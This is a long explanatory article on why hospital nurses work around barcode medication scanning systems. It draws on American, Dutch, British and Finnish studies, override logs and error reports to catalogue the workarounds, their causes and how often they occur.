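# Why frontline staff work around safety technology, from hospital barcode scanners to AI permission prompts

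## What a workaround is and how the barcode check works

A workaround is a practice that departs from the prescribed procedure to get past a real or perceived obstacle to the work. Workarounds matter for safety because many safeguards (devices, software checks or required steps meant to stop an error before it does harm) work only if someone takes a particular action. For example, a nurse has to scan a wristband, a doctor has to read an alert, and a programmer has to look at a command before letting an AI agent run it.

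Much of the research on workarounds comes from hospitals, where one of the most closely studied safeguards is barcode medication administration (BCMA). A nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the order. Hospitals bought these systems because errors made at the bedside are rarely caught. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a bulletin based on error reports from the state's hospitals, cites a 1995 study in which 39% of medication errors arose when a doctor prescribed a drug and 38% when a nurse gave it. Staff caught close to half of the prescribing errors before they reached a patient, but only 2% of the administration errors. A pharmacist or nurse may notice a mistake in a prescription, but usually nobody checks the drug after the nurse who gives it.

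*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 37 million medication administration errors a year in English hospitals, of which 2.8 million cause moderate or severe harm. Barcode scanners are now standard equipment in US hospitals. In a 2014 survey, 93.7% of 325 US hospitals reported using one, according to *Scanning medication administration systems* (Raban, Gates and Westbrook, 2021), an evidence review for Australia's national commission on healthcare safety.

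### The procedure

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, break the nurse's part into seven steps:

1. Scan your own ID badge, which opens the system and ties what follows to your name.
2. Fetch the drugs from the supply area.
3. Check the labels by eye against the patient's electronic medication record, the on-screen list of what doctors have ordered and what nurses have already given.
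4. Scan the barcode on each drug.
5. Scan the barcode on the patient's wristband.
6. Give the drugs.
7. Record that you gave them.

The order of the scans varies a little. At the hospital in *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration*, nurses scan their badges last, as a kind of signature. But every version includes a scan of the patient, the nurse and each drug.

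The software runs the check after the nurse scans the patient's wristband and before the nurse gives the drug. By then it has identified the patient and the product and strength of each package, and it looks for an active order that matches these and the time of day. The aim is to confirm the five rights that nurses learn: right patient, drug, dose, route and time. If something does not match, the system alerts the nurse on the screen, with a sound, or both. Depending on the system, the alert may mean that the drug is wrong, that no order exists, that the dose is early or above the daily maximum, or that the patient is allergic.

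The nurse can then fix the problem or override the alert, which means going ahead by a route that the system itself offers and usually records. The systems that Koppel and colleagues studied prompted nurses for a reason. For example, the pharmacy might have sent a 20 mg tablet for a 10 mg order, so the nurse gave half. Most alerts are soft stops, which the user can dismiss, sometimes by pressing Enter once. Hard stops, which the user cannot pass without outside help, are rarer.

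The scanner makes the same beep whether the product is correct or not, so someone has to look at the screen to see the result of the comparison. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization that collects reports of drug errors, warned about this in *Scanner Beep Only Means the Barcode Has Been Scanned* (2011).

### What it catches and what it cannot

A report in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a nurse who drew up drugs for one patient and walked into another patient's room without realizing it. The nurse scanned each drug, then the wristband of the person in the bed. The software compared the two, and the screen showed that this was the wrong patient before any drug had been given. The check had worked as intended, by detecting the mistake while the nurse could still correct it. But the nurse did not look at the screen, and the patient received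 three drugs meant for somebody else.

Other errors never produce an alert. The software only compares a barcode with an order, so it misses a mistake in either. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, the pharmacy had stuck a label for hydrogen peroxide, which was meant for a patient's face, over the label on a bottle of magnesium citrate. Staff scan the pharmacy's label, so the software would have approved the bottle. In another, a doctor ordered Lamictal (lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug) and the pharmacy entered lamivudine, an antiviral. The scan matched the wrong drug to the wrong order, and a doctor caught the error by reading the medication list. In one national error database, mislabelling was the most common cause of barcode-related errors in the summer of 2006.

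The check also can't catch errors made after the scan. One nurse scanned an antibiotic and the right patient's wristband, put the drug down to answer a call bell, came back within about five minutes and hung it for the wrong patient. Another scanned sodium bicarbonate correctly, then picked up a morphine syringe lying nearby.

The barcode check protects against dose and route errors less than the phrase "five rights" suggests, because a barcode identifies a package, not what the nurse does with it. A nurse in Pennsylvania scanned a 1 mg tablet for a 0.5 mg order and forgot to break it. ISMP's *Implement Strategies to Prevent Persistent Medication Errors and Hazards* (2024) describes a nurse who had no oral syringe to hand, drew liquid oxycodone into an injection syringe and injected it into a vein. Scanning the cup would not have caught this error, because the medication would have matched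 the order.

### Workarounds, slips and sabotage

*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of Australian nurses. It defines workarounds as practices that diverge from what the organization prescribes or intends, in order to get around an actual or perceived barrier to a goal, or to reach the goal more readily. The definition is broad enough to include practices that avoid nonexistent obstacles or are merely convenient. It also leaves open whether a given workaround is a good idea, a question on which people who study nursing still disagree.

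A workaround does have to be intentional. The nurse who picked up the morphine was trying to follow the procedure, so that was a slip, in which a person means to do one thing and does another. Sabotage is also deliberate, but the saboteur wants the safeguard to fail or someone to be harmed. A nurse who works around a scanner usually wants the right drug to reach the right patient, which is the scanner's purpose, but also wants to finish before the next three patients' doses are late. The distinction matters in practice because telling staff to concentrate doesn't fix a wristband that won't scan, and the workaround will recur until the wristband is fixed.

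Workarounds of the barcode check take four forms, and they differ in what they leave behind in the system's records.

The simplest workaround is to skip a step. A Pennsylvania nurse who was supposed to restart heparin, a blood thinner, hung the heart drug esmolol instead and never scanned it, so no alert could appear. If a nurse skips the scan but still records the dose, an auditor can find the entry for a drug given without a scan. If the nurse records nothing, the dose stays on the list as due. In one case, a second nurse saw that a dose of the blood pressure drug ramipril was still listed as due and gave it again.

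Staff can also do the steps out of order. A nurse may record a tablet as taken before the patient has swallowed it, or scan after giving the drug. Every entry is still present and looks normal, so it is hard for anyone who wasn't in the room to tell a late scan from a proper one. When the scan is late, any alert comes after the patient has received the drug.

In the third form, the nurse completes the step with a substitute. Nurses in Pennsylvania kept spare wristbands on a ring and scanned those, or scanned one methadone tablet and typed in the full dose. ISMP uses the term "proxy scanning" for scanning a barcode that comes from something other than the product itself. The record shows only a normal scan.

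A death that ISMP reported in 2023 shows how reasonable a workaround can seem to the people using it. A patient was due to drink Suprep, a bowel preparation, before a colonoscopy. The nurse had picked up NaturaLyte, an acid concentrate for dialysis machines, and tried several times to scan it without success. The nurse rightly called the pharmacy, and a pharmacist, without looking at the container, sent up a printed label with the barcode for Suprep. The nurse put the label on the container, scanned the patient and the label, and gave the drink. The patient died the next morning. The failed scans had been the only sign that the product was wrong, but the nurse and the pharmacist both took them for a barcode problem.

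The last form is overriding or silencing the warning. An override leaves the fullest trace of any workaround, because the system logs the alert, the override and often the user's reason. One Pennsylvania nurse got a "wrong drug" alert because the pharmacy had sent Librium (chlordiazepoxide) instead of Thorazine (chlorpromazine). The nurse read the package, thought the name was right, and overrode the alert. Muting the alarm, or leaving the computer cart in the corridor where nobody at the bedside can see the screen, may leave no trace in the record of the dose. Hospitals provide overrides for emergencies, and using one in an emergency is part of the procedure. An override becomes a workaround when staff use it to get past the ordinary obstacles of a shift.

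Koppel and colleagues catalogued fifteen workarounds at five American hospitals. They list the system's logs as a source for only three: not scanning the patient's wristband, not scanning the drug, and recording a partial dose as a full one. They learned of the others by watching and interviewing nurses, sitting in on meetings, and mapping with staff how the process could fail.

This affects how to read the scanning rate, which is the share of doses or wristbands that the system records as scanned. It is the easiest figure for hospitals to obtain. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, nurses at 85 facilities of one American hospital chain scanned 64% of wristbands and 86% of drug labels in June 2004. A wristband on a key ring would count towards the 64%, so the share scanned on a patient's wrist was at most 64%.

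### What the check achieves

The best-known evaluation is *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, New England Journal of Medicine, 2010). The researchers compared units at an academic hospital before and after it introduced barcode scanning together with an electronic medication record. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses across 35 wards. Leaving aside doses given too early or too late, they found errors in 11.5% of doses without the new system and 6.8% with it, a relative fall of 41.4%. Errors with the potential to injure a patient fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Timing errors fell by 27.3%, and mistakes in copying out orders disappeared.

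That is roughly one fewer error for every 21 doses, which is a lot on a busy ward. About one dose in fifteen still has an error with the scanner in place.

The study covered only one hospital and did not assign wards at random. The scanner arrived with the electronic record, so the result reflects both, and some of the gain may have come from getting rid of paper. The study also counted errors that could have caused harm rather than actual harm. A smaller study in a neonatal intensive care unit, which Raban and colleagues summarize, did measure harm. Preventable injuries from drugs fell from 0.86 to 0.43 per 1,000 doses, mostly because nurses missed fewer doses.

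Reviewers differ in how confident they are that scanning reduces errors. In 2010 Young, Slebodnik and Sands had few studies to go on, and their *Bar code technology and medication administration error* found no consistent fall in the overall error rate. Hutton, Ding and Wellman (2021), in *The effects of bar-coding technology on medication errors*, found reductions in every study they included. Raban and colleagues take a middle position, which seems the fairest. They judge that scanning probably reduces errors, but eight of their eleven studies only compared results before and after its introduction, with no control group, and none was a randomized trial. Results on timing are mixed, partly because electronic records show late doses that paper charts would have hidden. In one study the error rate fell by more than a third on one ward and did not change significantly on another, a difference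 the researchers attributed to the wards' different habits in giving drugs.

The results may also not apply everywhere. American hospitals mostly supply drugs in single-dose packs, each with its own barcode. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that British wards mostly use stock in the manufacturers' original packs, and that patients often bring their own medicines from home, whose barcodes may differ from those of the hospital's stock. Tan, Bingham and Tong (2025) looked for studies of hospitals without single-dose dispensing and found four. Three gave weak or moderate evidence that scanning reduces some kinds of error, and one gave weak evidence that it increases wrong-time doses. The British team is studying when and why scanning helps. Mahmoud presented *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety* in October 2025 and reported that the team was still testing thirteen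 hypotheses.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish "work as imagined", which is how the people who design rules and equipment think a job is done, from "work as done", which is how it is actually done. The seven steps above are work as imagined. They assume one patient at a time, a readable label, a charged scanner, a tablet of the strength the doctor ordered, and no interruptions from call bells.

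For each of two Australian hospitals, Debono and colleagues mapped the official procedure, using its policies, its training sessions and the staff who had installed the system. They then shadowed nurses, compared what they saw with the map, and asked about the differences. A 2021 study by Mulac and colleagues also compared practice with policy. According to the website Patient Safety Solutions, nurses departed from the prescribed tasks for 66% of patients when preparing drugs and 71% when giving them, and did not scan 29% of drugs and 20% of wristbands. Most of the departures came from policies that made it harder to use the scanner safely and from poor design of the technology.

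## Five American hospitals, 2003 to 2006: fifteen ways around the scanner and their causes

The seven steps of the barcode check come from a 2008 paper by Koppel and colleagues, which is mostly about what nurses did instead. Tosha Wetterneck and Ben-Tzion Karsh had been studying scanner use at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the Midwest, and Joel Telles had separately been studying it at four suburban East Coast hospitals with 929 beds between them. When they compared notes, they realized they had been watching the same behavior. They pooled their material with Ross Koppel, a sociologist, who also interviewed managers and pharmacists at one more East Coast hospital.

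The hospitals used two commercial systems, one from Siemens and one from McKesson, which together held about 30% of the market outside government hospitals. The Siemens system used computers mounted on wheeled drug carts and wireless scanners. The McKesson system used handheld devices that scanned barcodes and displayed the patient's medication record.

### How the researchers looked

Nobody had published a full list of workarounds for them to start from. They also doubted that any one method would produce it, since nurses do not advertise what they do against the rules. So they combined five:

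- They made 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs and shadowed 31 nurses, at two of the hospitals, on day and evening shifts.
- They interviewed 29 nurses who used the scanners, and 13 pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT staff.
- They sat in on the hospitals' own meetings about the scanners from 2003 to 2006.
- At the Midwestern hospital, they took part in a failure modes and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process and lists the ways each step could go wrong. The team found 202 possible failures in the handling of drugs, 92 of which involved the scanner.
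- They analyzed one month of override records, for December 2005, from the four suburban hospitals.

The researchers used findings from one method to inform another. If nurses often typed a particular reason into the override screen, observers knew to look for it on the ward, and a remark made during a drug round could explain an entry in the log. The researchers checked each possible workaround against hospital policy to confirm that it broke a rule, and kept only those that someone had seen, reported or documented.

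The evidence for the fifteen workarounds is uneven. One has evidence from all five methods, and two others have evidence from every method except the interviews. Another, giving a dose without checking for new orders, has evidence only from the failure analysis.

### The fifteen workarounds

Koppel and colleagues sorted the workarounds by whether staff left out a step, did the steps in the wrong order, or added a step of their own.

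| Group | Workaround | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Step left out | Scan a drug without first reading its label against the medication list | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Prescribe without reviewing the electronic medication record (doctors) | Poor monitoring; wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Give a drug without reading the conditions attached to the order | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
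| | Skip the second person's check of a high-risk drug, or sign it without looking | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Give a dose without checking for new orders | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Give a drug without scanning the patient | Wrong patient |
| | Give a drug without scanning the drug | Wrong drug, dose, route or time |
| Wrong order | Record a drug as given before the patient has taken it | Missed dose, or a dose that differs from the record |
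| Added step | Scan a copy of the patient's barcode that is not on the patient | Wrong patient |
| | Prepare, scan and carry drugs for several patients at once | Wrong patient |
| | Scan a label after separating it from the drug | Wrong drug, dose or route |
| | Scan one package several times for a dose made up of several packages | Wrong drug or dose |
| | Take the scanner into the room and leave the cart outside | Wrong patient |
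| | Give part of a dose and record all of it | Wrong dose |
| | Turn off the sound of the alarms | Wrong patient, drug, dose, route or time |

Staff had stuck the copied barcodes to desks, doorjambs, supply cupboards, clipboards and the scanners. Some nurses carried them on belt rings, or wore several patients' wristbands on one arm.

A few of the fifteen are hard to call workarounds if the word means a deliberate departure from procedure. For example, one system could not fit all of a drug's information on one screen, so nurses had to click an icon to see the rest. The icon looked the same whether or not there was more to see, and nurses missed information. Some doctors did not check the medication record because they had no login or no training. Koppel and colleagues included these cases because their definition covers any staff action that departs from the rules or from what the designers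 intended.

### Thirty-one causes

The researchers then listed the probable causes under five headings. The last column shows how many workarounds they linked to at least one cause under each heading.

| Heading | Causes | Workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (11) | Session times out; several screens for one action; several attempts to read one barcode; the same beep for most functions; information hard to find; cart or scanner too bulky; lost network connection; flat batteries and broken equipment; dislike of the system; other scanning failures; too much trust in the system | 15 |
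| Task (3) | Unusual packaging or procedure; scanning slower than the alternative; packaging already thrown away | 14 |
| Organization (12) | Ward has only part of the dose, or too large a dose; drug not in the hospital's catalogue; order not yet in the system; no readable barcode on the drug; no readable barcode on the patient; pharmacy stocking practices; poor training; too few staff; belief that the task is another department's job; ignorance of what scanning is for; ignorance of hospital policy; procedure that does not fit the work, as in emergencies | 15 |
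| Patient (2) | Wristband out of reach, for example under sterile drapes; patient asleep, agitated or in the shower | 7 |
| Environment (3) | Drug stored away from the scanner; noise; no wireless signal | 7 |

Koppel and colleagues classed unreadable barcodes as an organizational problem rather than a technical one, because the hospital decides how to label drugs, when to replace wristbands and what to do with medicines from home. In some cases, staff could not scan a drug because someone had covered its barcode with a sticker reminding them to scan it.

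The heading "technology" covers attitudes as well as equipment. Some nurses avoided the system because they found it slow, while others trusted it so much that they stopped reading labels and wristbands themselves.

Sometimes a sensible reaction to a problem made it worse. After trouble with flat batteries, staff began charging the batteries continually, which made them fail sooner. One of the hospital systems eventually replaced the batteries in every machine.

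The researchers linked 19 of the 31 causes to giving a drug without scanning it, and linked slow or awkward scanning to 14 of the 15 workarounds. This overlap makes workarounds hard to get rid of. If a hospital buys better batteries, it removes one of the 19 reasons for skipping the drug scan, but a nurse who is short of time or has a torn label will still skip it.

### Four chains from cause to error

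The computer cart shows most clearly how an obstacle can lead to an error. The cart may be too wide for the room, or a power cable may keep it in the corridor. ISMP adds that visitors, medical equipment or a slight bump in the doorway can also keep it out. So the nurse scans the drugs in the corridor, then takes them and the scanner to the bedside and scans the wristband. The scanner beeps, as it does for any barcode it can read. If this is the wrong patient, the warning appears on the cart's screen in the corridor, where the nurse can't see it. In an interview for *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety* (Today's Hospitalist, 2008), Koppel described nurses who saw the words "wrong patient" only after they had given the drug and returned to the corridor.

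Nurses sometimes copy a patient's wristband because a drug is stored far from the bed. Insulin has to stay cold, so it isn't on the cart, and the nurse needs the drug's barcode and the patient's in the same place to compare them. In the interview, Koppel gave the example of a refrigerator two floors and a long corridor away. No nurse will push an 87-year-old patient that far to scan a wristband, so the nurse prints a second one and takes it along. The software then confirms that the insulin matches the patient named on the copy, but it can't confirm that the nurse gives it to that patient, which is the purpose of scanning the wristband.

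A third chain begins when the pharmacy sends a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order. The rules require the nurse to record a partial dose, explain why, and create a new order for the rest. It is quicker to scan the one tablet twice, give it, and try to remember the other 10 mg when it arrives. If the nurse forgets, the record shows a full dose when the patient has had only half. Packages that are too large can also make the record overstate the dose. A nurse who scans a 10 mg syringe of morphine and gives the 4 mg that the doctor ordered has to correct the entry, or the record will show 10 mg. The next doctor may then rely on that figure when deciding how much pain relief the patient needs.

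Rushing can also leave drugs without labels. Some nurses took all of a patient's tablets out of their packets, stuck the barcodes on a sleeve or on the cart, and scanned them in one motion. Any tablets the patient could not swallow stayed on the cart, so as it went from room to room, loose tablets built up that nobody could identify by scanning.

Koppel and colleagues used the five rights and the failure analysis to work out which errors each workaround could lead to. They did not observe, or try to observe, these chains ending in harm. They say their data cannot show which workarounds or causes produce the most errors, or how serious those errors are.

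Error reports show that mistakes from such chains can reach the patient. One case in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory began with an order for digoxin, a heart drug, which the ward kept in 60 mL bottles. The usual dose is 2.5 to 5 mL, but the nurse misread the order as 60 mL and also picked up the wrong bottle, which contained the antidepressant doxepin. The scan produced the message "drug not on profile". Instead of investigating the message, the nurse manually replaced the pharmacy's product code for digoxin with the one for doxepin and gave the patient all 60 mL.

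Such reports can't show how often workarounds lead to errors, because nobody files a report on a workaround that ends well. To find out whether errors are more common when nurses work around the scanner, observers have to watch many doses given with and without workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* reports a study of this kind from the Netherlands.

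### What the override records contain

The override log is the closest thing to a count of workarounds in the American study. In December 2005 the four suburban hospitals recorded 307,698 doses. For 274,550 (89.2%), either no alert appeared or the nurse responded to one by cancelling or changing the drug. Nurses overrode the system for the other 33,148. The researchers excluded 1,376 of these, mostly because the reason was unclear or the nurse was catching up on paperwork. That left 31,772 overrides, or 10.3% of doses. The rate for checks of the patient's identity was 4.2%. Some of the paper's subtotals for patient checks do not add up, so the percentages are safer to use.

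The system logs an override whenever a nurse records a dose without a confirming scan, whether the scan produced a mismatch, the barcode wouldn't read or the nurse never tried to scan it. The nurse then has to choose a reason from a menu or type one in a text box. The overrides, logged for one dose in ten, can therefore include doses for which the nurse saw no warning.

For about 77% of the drug overrides (24,620), the reason given amounts to "it would not scan", which doesn't show whether the fault lay in the barcode, the scanner or something else. Another 5,062 were for a torn, worn or missing barcode. Just over 1,000 were for a dose or form of the drug that differed from the order, and 575 were for flat batteries or other equipment failures. Staff gave the reason that scanning was unnecessary for only three drug overrides in the whole month.

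About 60% of patient overrides (3,631) involved a missing or unreadable wristband. Patients cut wristbands off, chew them and soak them, and some arrive wearing one from an earlier admission. Equipment failures accounted for 1,334 overrides, and in 703 cases scanning did not fit the situation, for example because the patient was in isolation or away from the ward. One override can appear under two causes.

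These reasons may not be accurate. A nurse enters them to get past a screen, usually with patients waiting, and "would not scan" is both the least embarrassing explanation and the least likely to prompt questions. A nurse could enter it after ten attempts on a crumpled label, one attempt, or none. Koppel and colleagues therefore treat the log as evidence that a cause exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

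Direct observation suggests that many of the complaints are genuine. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, compared two surgical wards at a London hospital, one of which had just started to use scanners. On that ward, an observer saw nurses scan 243 doses and get 14 warnings. Seven warnings came from barcodes the system didn't recognize, five from variable doses and half tablets, which the nurse had to enter by hand, and one from an early dose. Only one caught a real mistake, when a nurse had picked up tablets of an antibiotic that the doctor had ordered as an injection. The sample is small and comes from the first weeks of a new system, but it gives an idea of the kinds of warnings nurses get used to.

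The American hospitals' figures show a similar pattern. From June 2006 to May 2007, their scanners produced 23,828 alerts, about 65 a day, after which the nurse apparently switched to a different drug or patient. This is strong evidence that the check is worth having. But in December 2005, nurses at the same hospitals recorded more than 1,000 drug overrides a day. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but nurses there would have seen many more failed scans than caught errors.

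### Why a copied wristband counts as compliance

The override log shows when nurses told the system they had not scanned. But scanning a copied wristband leaves only a record of a normal scan, because the copy encodes the same identification number as the original.

Suppose two nurses each have a patient with a chewed wristband. The first tries to scan it, fails, confirms the patient's name by asking, and overrides the system, giving the true reason. The second scans a copy of the barcode taped to the doorjamb. The first nurse lowers the ward's scanning rate and the second raises it, although the first did more to verify the patient's identity.

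Barakat and Franklin found a mild case of this in London. Nurses checked the identity of 35 of 47 patients (74%) on the ward without scanners, and of all 43 on the ward with them. But the scanners were attached to computer carts, which the hospital's infection control rules kept out of single rooms. For the three patients in those rooms, nurses scanned a sticker from the patient's notes and checked the wristband by eye. The electronic record would have looked the same if they had skipped the wristband. Three different nurses scanned stickers this way, which suggested to Barakat and Franklin that the practice might already be fairly common.

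The Leapfrog Group, which rates hospitals on behalf of employers who pay for health care, gives American hospitals a reason to care about their recorded scanning rate. According to its *Factsheet* (2026), a hospital meets the standard only if it scans both the patient and the drug for 95% of bedside doses on the units that use the system. Copied wristbands would help a hospital reach 95%. Leapfrog seems to be aware of the problem, because it also requires at least six of eight practices meant to prevent workarounds.

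Only three of the fifteen workarounds showed up in the logs, so the 10.3% override rate is best read as a lower limit on how often nurses departed from the procedure. In the Dutch study, observers watched the nurses and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of doses. The hospitals and definitions differ, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how much the American logs missed.

Observation can miss workarounds too. The American nurses knew that someone was watching them give drugs, which would tend to make them follow the rules more closely. The researchers also would not have counted a workaround that a hospital had come to accept as good practice. Both problems would make the list of fifteen too short. The choice of hospitals might also have shortened it, because they were well regarded and had more money and skill to devote to technology than most.

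### Whether the causes persist

The override records are more than twenty years old, and batteries, scanners and wireless networks have improved since then. If the causes were mainly early problems with new technology, they should be less common now.

*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All 11 reported obstacles to scanning, and eight reported workarounds. The obstacles included damaged wristbands, drugs without barcodes, flat batteries, carts that don't fit, and alarms that sound like confirmations.

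The review is weaker evidence of persistence than its date suggests. Its 11 studies appeared between 2007 and 2021, and one of them is the paper by Koppel and colleagues, so some of the agreement is the same finding counted again. Kuitunen and colleagues also did not grade the quality of the studies. The review does show that similar obstacles turned up in countries with different ways of supplying drugs, including the Netherlands, Argentina and China.

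The review also adds a cause missing from the list of 31. Some studies reported that managers compared scanning performance between wards or individual nurses, and that nurses felt guilt and stigma when they couldn't complete the procedure. Nurses considered the comparisons unfair because the obstacles were outside their control. Nurses could protect their figures by scanning a copied wristband, although the review does not report whether anyone did so for that reason.

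Two studies of children's wards cover more recent conditions. For *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (2026), Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues held focus groups in January 2023 with 14 clinical pharmacists at a children's hospital in Helsinki. The hospital had introduced scanning in 2020 as part of a new electronic record system, so its equipment was nearly two decades newer than some of the American hospitals'.

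Much of the trouble in Helsinki came from packaging. Manufacturers often print the barcode on the cardboard box rather than the glass ampoule inside. If the drug has to stay cold, staff can't leave the whole box out while they prepare one dose. So they cut the barcodes off the boxes, kept them in the medicine room and scanned those. This is proxy scanning, the practice behind the death from dialysis concentrate, and in Helsinki it had become routine.

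Staff also did the steps in the wrong order. One pharmacist described scanning the ingredients of an infusion in one place, then mixing them from memory in another room, and said that scanning gives little protection when done separately. Others mentioned people who scanned one ampoule after using several, or who recorded drugs at the nurses' station instead of the bedside. Some skipped the scan for a sleeping child in case the scanner's light or beep woke them. In the American hospitals, nurses had muted alarms for the same reason.

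The pharmacists thought scanning made their work safer and did not want to go back to the old methods. Their accounts of what nurses did at the bedside are second-hand, and all the pharmacists worked at one hospital.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) is based mainly on observation. Between October 2020 and May 2022, one researcher, a children's pharmacist, spent 230 hours on three children's wards in the north of England. The quoted remarks about barcodes all come from one 28-bed ward in a specialist hospital.

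The hospital used more than one system for identifying patients, so staff had to give each child a new wristband on arrival, and the printer often didn't work. The scanners depended on laptops that staff had to wheel from room to room, and colleagues had often taken the laptops to use for something else. Liquid medicines, which children take more often than adults, dripped down the bottles and made the labels unreadable. Medicines that parents brought from home would not scan. Debono and colleagues saw Australian nurses, who had similar trouble getting the computer to the patient, leave it in the corridor and memorize the patient's details.

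Equipment, labels and ward layout were still causing workarounds in the 2020s, at least in the hospitals researchers studied, but nobody can tell from a handful of wards how common this is. American safety organizations evidently still consider workarounds a problem. ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns for 2024* (2024) ranked workarounds of barcode systems second. On its own list, ECRI's affiliate ISMP included a narrower problem, the lack of a proper hospital process for dealing with a drug that won't scan. Both lists reflect expert judgment, and ISMP chose its hazards partly because hospitals could avoid them.

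One English nurse explained that struggling with a barcode would delay the patient's care, "so I'll override it and manually sign it off". This was reasonable if the manual check was a good one, but that check had already become a formality. The hospital required a second nurse to verify most drugs independently, and managers had brought in the scanners partly to enforce this. But on all three wards, Sutherland and colleagues found that few nurses carried out the second check in full. Typically, one nurse held up a bottle and named the drug and the amount, and the other said yes or no.

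The hospital repeatedly urged staff to scan more. A pharmacy manager told the researcher that the hospital should scrap the system if it wasn't working as intended, but that some ward managers liked having the data.

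## Four Dutch hospitals, 2014 to 2016: how often nurses deviate and whether errors follow

The American study could not show how often nurses used most of its fifteen workarounds, or whether errors followed. A Dutch team investigated both questions by watching nurses at four of the eight hospitals in the Netherlands that used barcode systems when it planned the study.

Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues described their methods in a 2017 protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. They reported on errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018). *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) uses the same observations to look for conditions that make workarounds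 more likely.

### Disguised observation

The team used disguised observation, in which people know they are being watched but not what the observer is recording, to keep nurses from changing their behavior. The nurses agreed to have an observer with them on their drug rounds, under the cover story that the observer was monitoring the ward's drug distribution system.

The observers were three pharmacy students. The protocol required each to practise at a hospital outside the study, score at least eight out of ten in a written exam, and spend a trial week on the wards. During a round, a student followed one nurse and noted what the nurse did with each dose. Afterwards, the student compared the notes with the patients' orders to find errors and with the ward's written procedures to find workarounds.

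What counted as a workaround therefore depended on local rules. If a patient was asleep, nurses at one hospital were supposed to leave the drugs at the bedside, record them as given, and check on them at 2 a.m. Nurses at two others were supposed to leave the dose unrecorded and write a note. Recording a drug before the patient has taken it is one of the fifteen American workarounds, but it was the official procedure at the first hospital.

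### Nearly two doses in three

The students watched nurses give 6,021 doses. The team dropped 228 incomplete observations, leaving 5,793 doses that 272 nurses gave to 1,230 patients. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of those doses, or 62.7%. The team had assumed 8% when it calculated how many doses it needed to watch.

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives 66% instead. That would be about 3,820 doses, some 190 more than the 3,633 reported in the 2020 paper for the same 5,793 doses. The better figure is 62.7%, because the 2020 paper cites the 2018 paper as its source for 3,633, and its breakdowns by time of day and by staffing both add up to that number. The difference doesn't affect anything that follows.

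The most common workaround, scanning nothing at all, accounted for 36% of the doses with a workaround (23% of all doses). In another 28%, the nurse did not scan the patient, typically because the patient had no wristband. A further 11% involved the drug scan, such as scanning too early, scanning for several patients at once or ignoring an alert.

These are mostly blatant departures, and the nurses made them with an observer standing next to them.

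### Staffing and evening rounds

The 2020 paper uses odds ratios to measure how strongly each condition was associated with workarounds, adjusting for the others. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference.

| Condition | Compared with | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 (2.90–10.83) |
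| Round between 6 and 10 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 3.60 (2.11–6.14) |
| Round between 2 and 6 p.m. | 6 to 10 a.m. | 1.60 (1.05–2.45) |
| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 (1.51–4.44) |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 (1.31–3.84) |
| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 (1.20–3.07) |
| Drug from a rarely used class | Digestive and metabolic drugs | 1.49 (1.05–2.11) |
| Drug not taken by mouth | Drug taken by mouth | 1.28 (1.05–1.57) |
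| Fewer than 99% of drugs barcoded | 99% or more | 1.22 (0.47–3.15) |
| Nurse with more than two years' experience | Less experience | 1.03 (0.60–1.76) |
| Three or more drugs for the patient | One drug | 0.96 (0.66–1.41) |

The odds ratio of 5.61 describes a rise in workarounds from 45% of doses when nurses had five or fewer patients to roughly 82% when they had six or more, which is less than double, not a 5.61-fold increase. Nurses with five or fewer patients used workarounds in 1,412 of 3,167 doses, so the odds were 1,412 to 1,755, or about 0.8. Multiplying by 5.61 gives odds of about 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or 82%. This conversion is approximate because the statistical model also allows for differences between individual nurses and wards. The unadjusted figure for the busier shifts was 85%.

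Workload is a plausible explanation for this large difference, since nurses with more patients have less time to scan, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. Nurses averaged 4 and 5 patients at two of the hospitals and 6 and 7 at the other two, and each hospital had its own software and rules. Comparing busy shifts with quiet ones is therefore partly a comparison between two pairs of hospitals, and the model did not include the hospital as a factor. If the busier hospitals had a clumsier system, that could account for some of the 5.61.

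The evening result supports the workload explanation, but it is less independent evidence than it seems. Nurses used a workaround for 94% of doses between 6 and 10 p.m., compared with 54% in the morning. Adjusting for staffing and the other factors reduced the odds ratio from 8.79 to 3.60, so much of the evening effect was probably due to having fewer nurses on the ward after the day shift went home.

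The results for days of the week are harder to believe. The paper suggests that Sundays are quiet and weekdays busy, but Saturday has one of the highest odds ratios, and Tuesday, Thursday and Friday do not differ clearly from Sunday. In the unadjusted counts, Sunday has the highest share of workarounds of any day. Those counts also add up to 110 fewer than the total number of doses.

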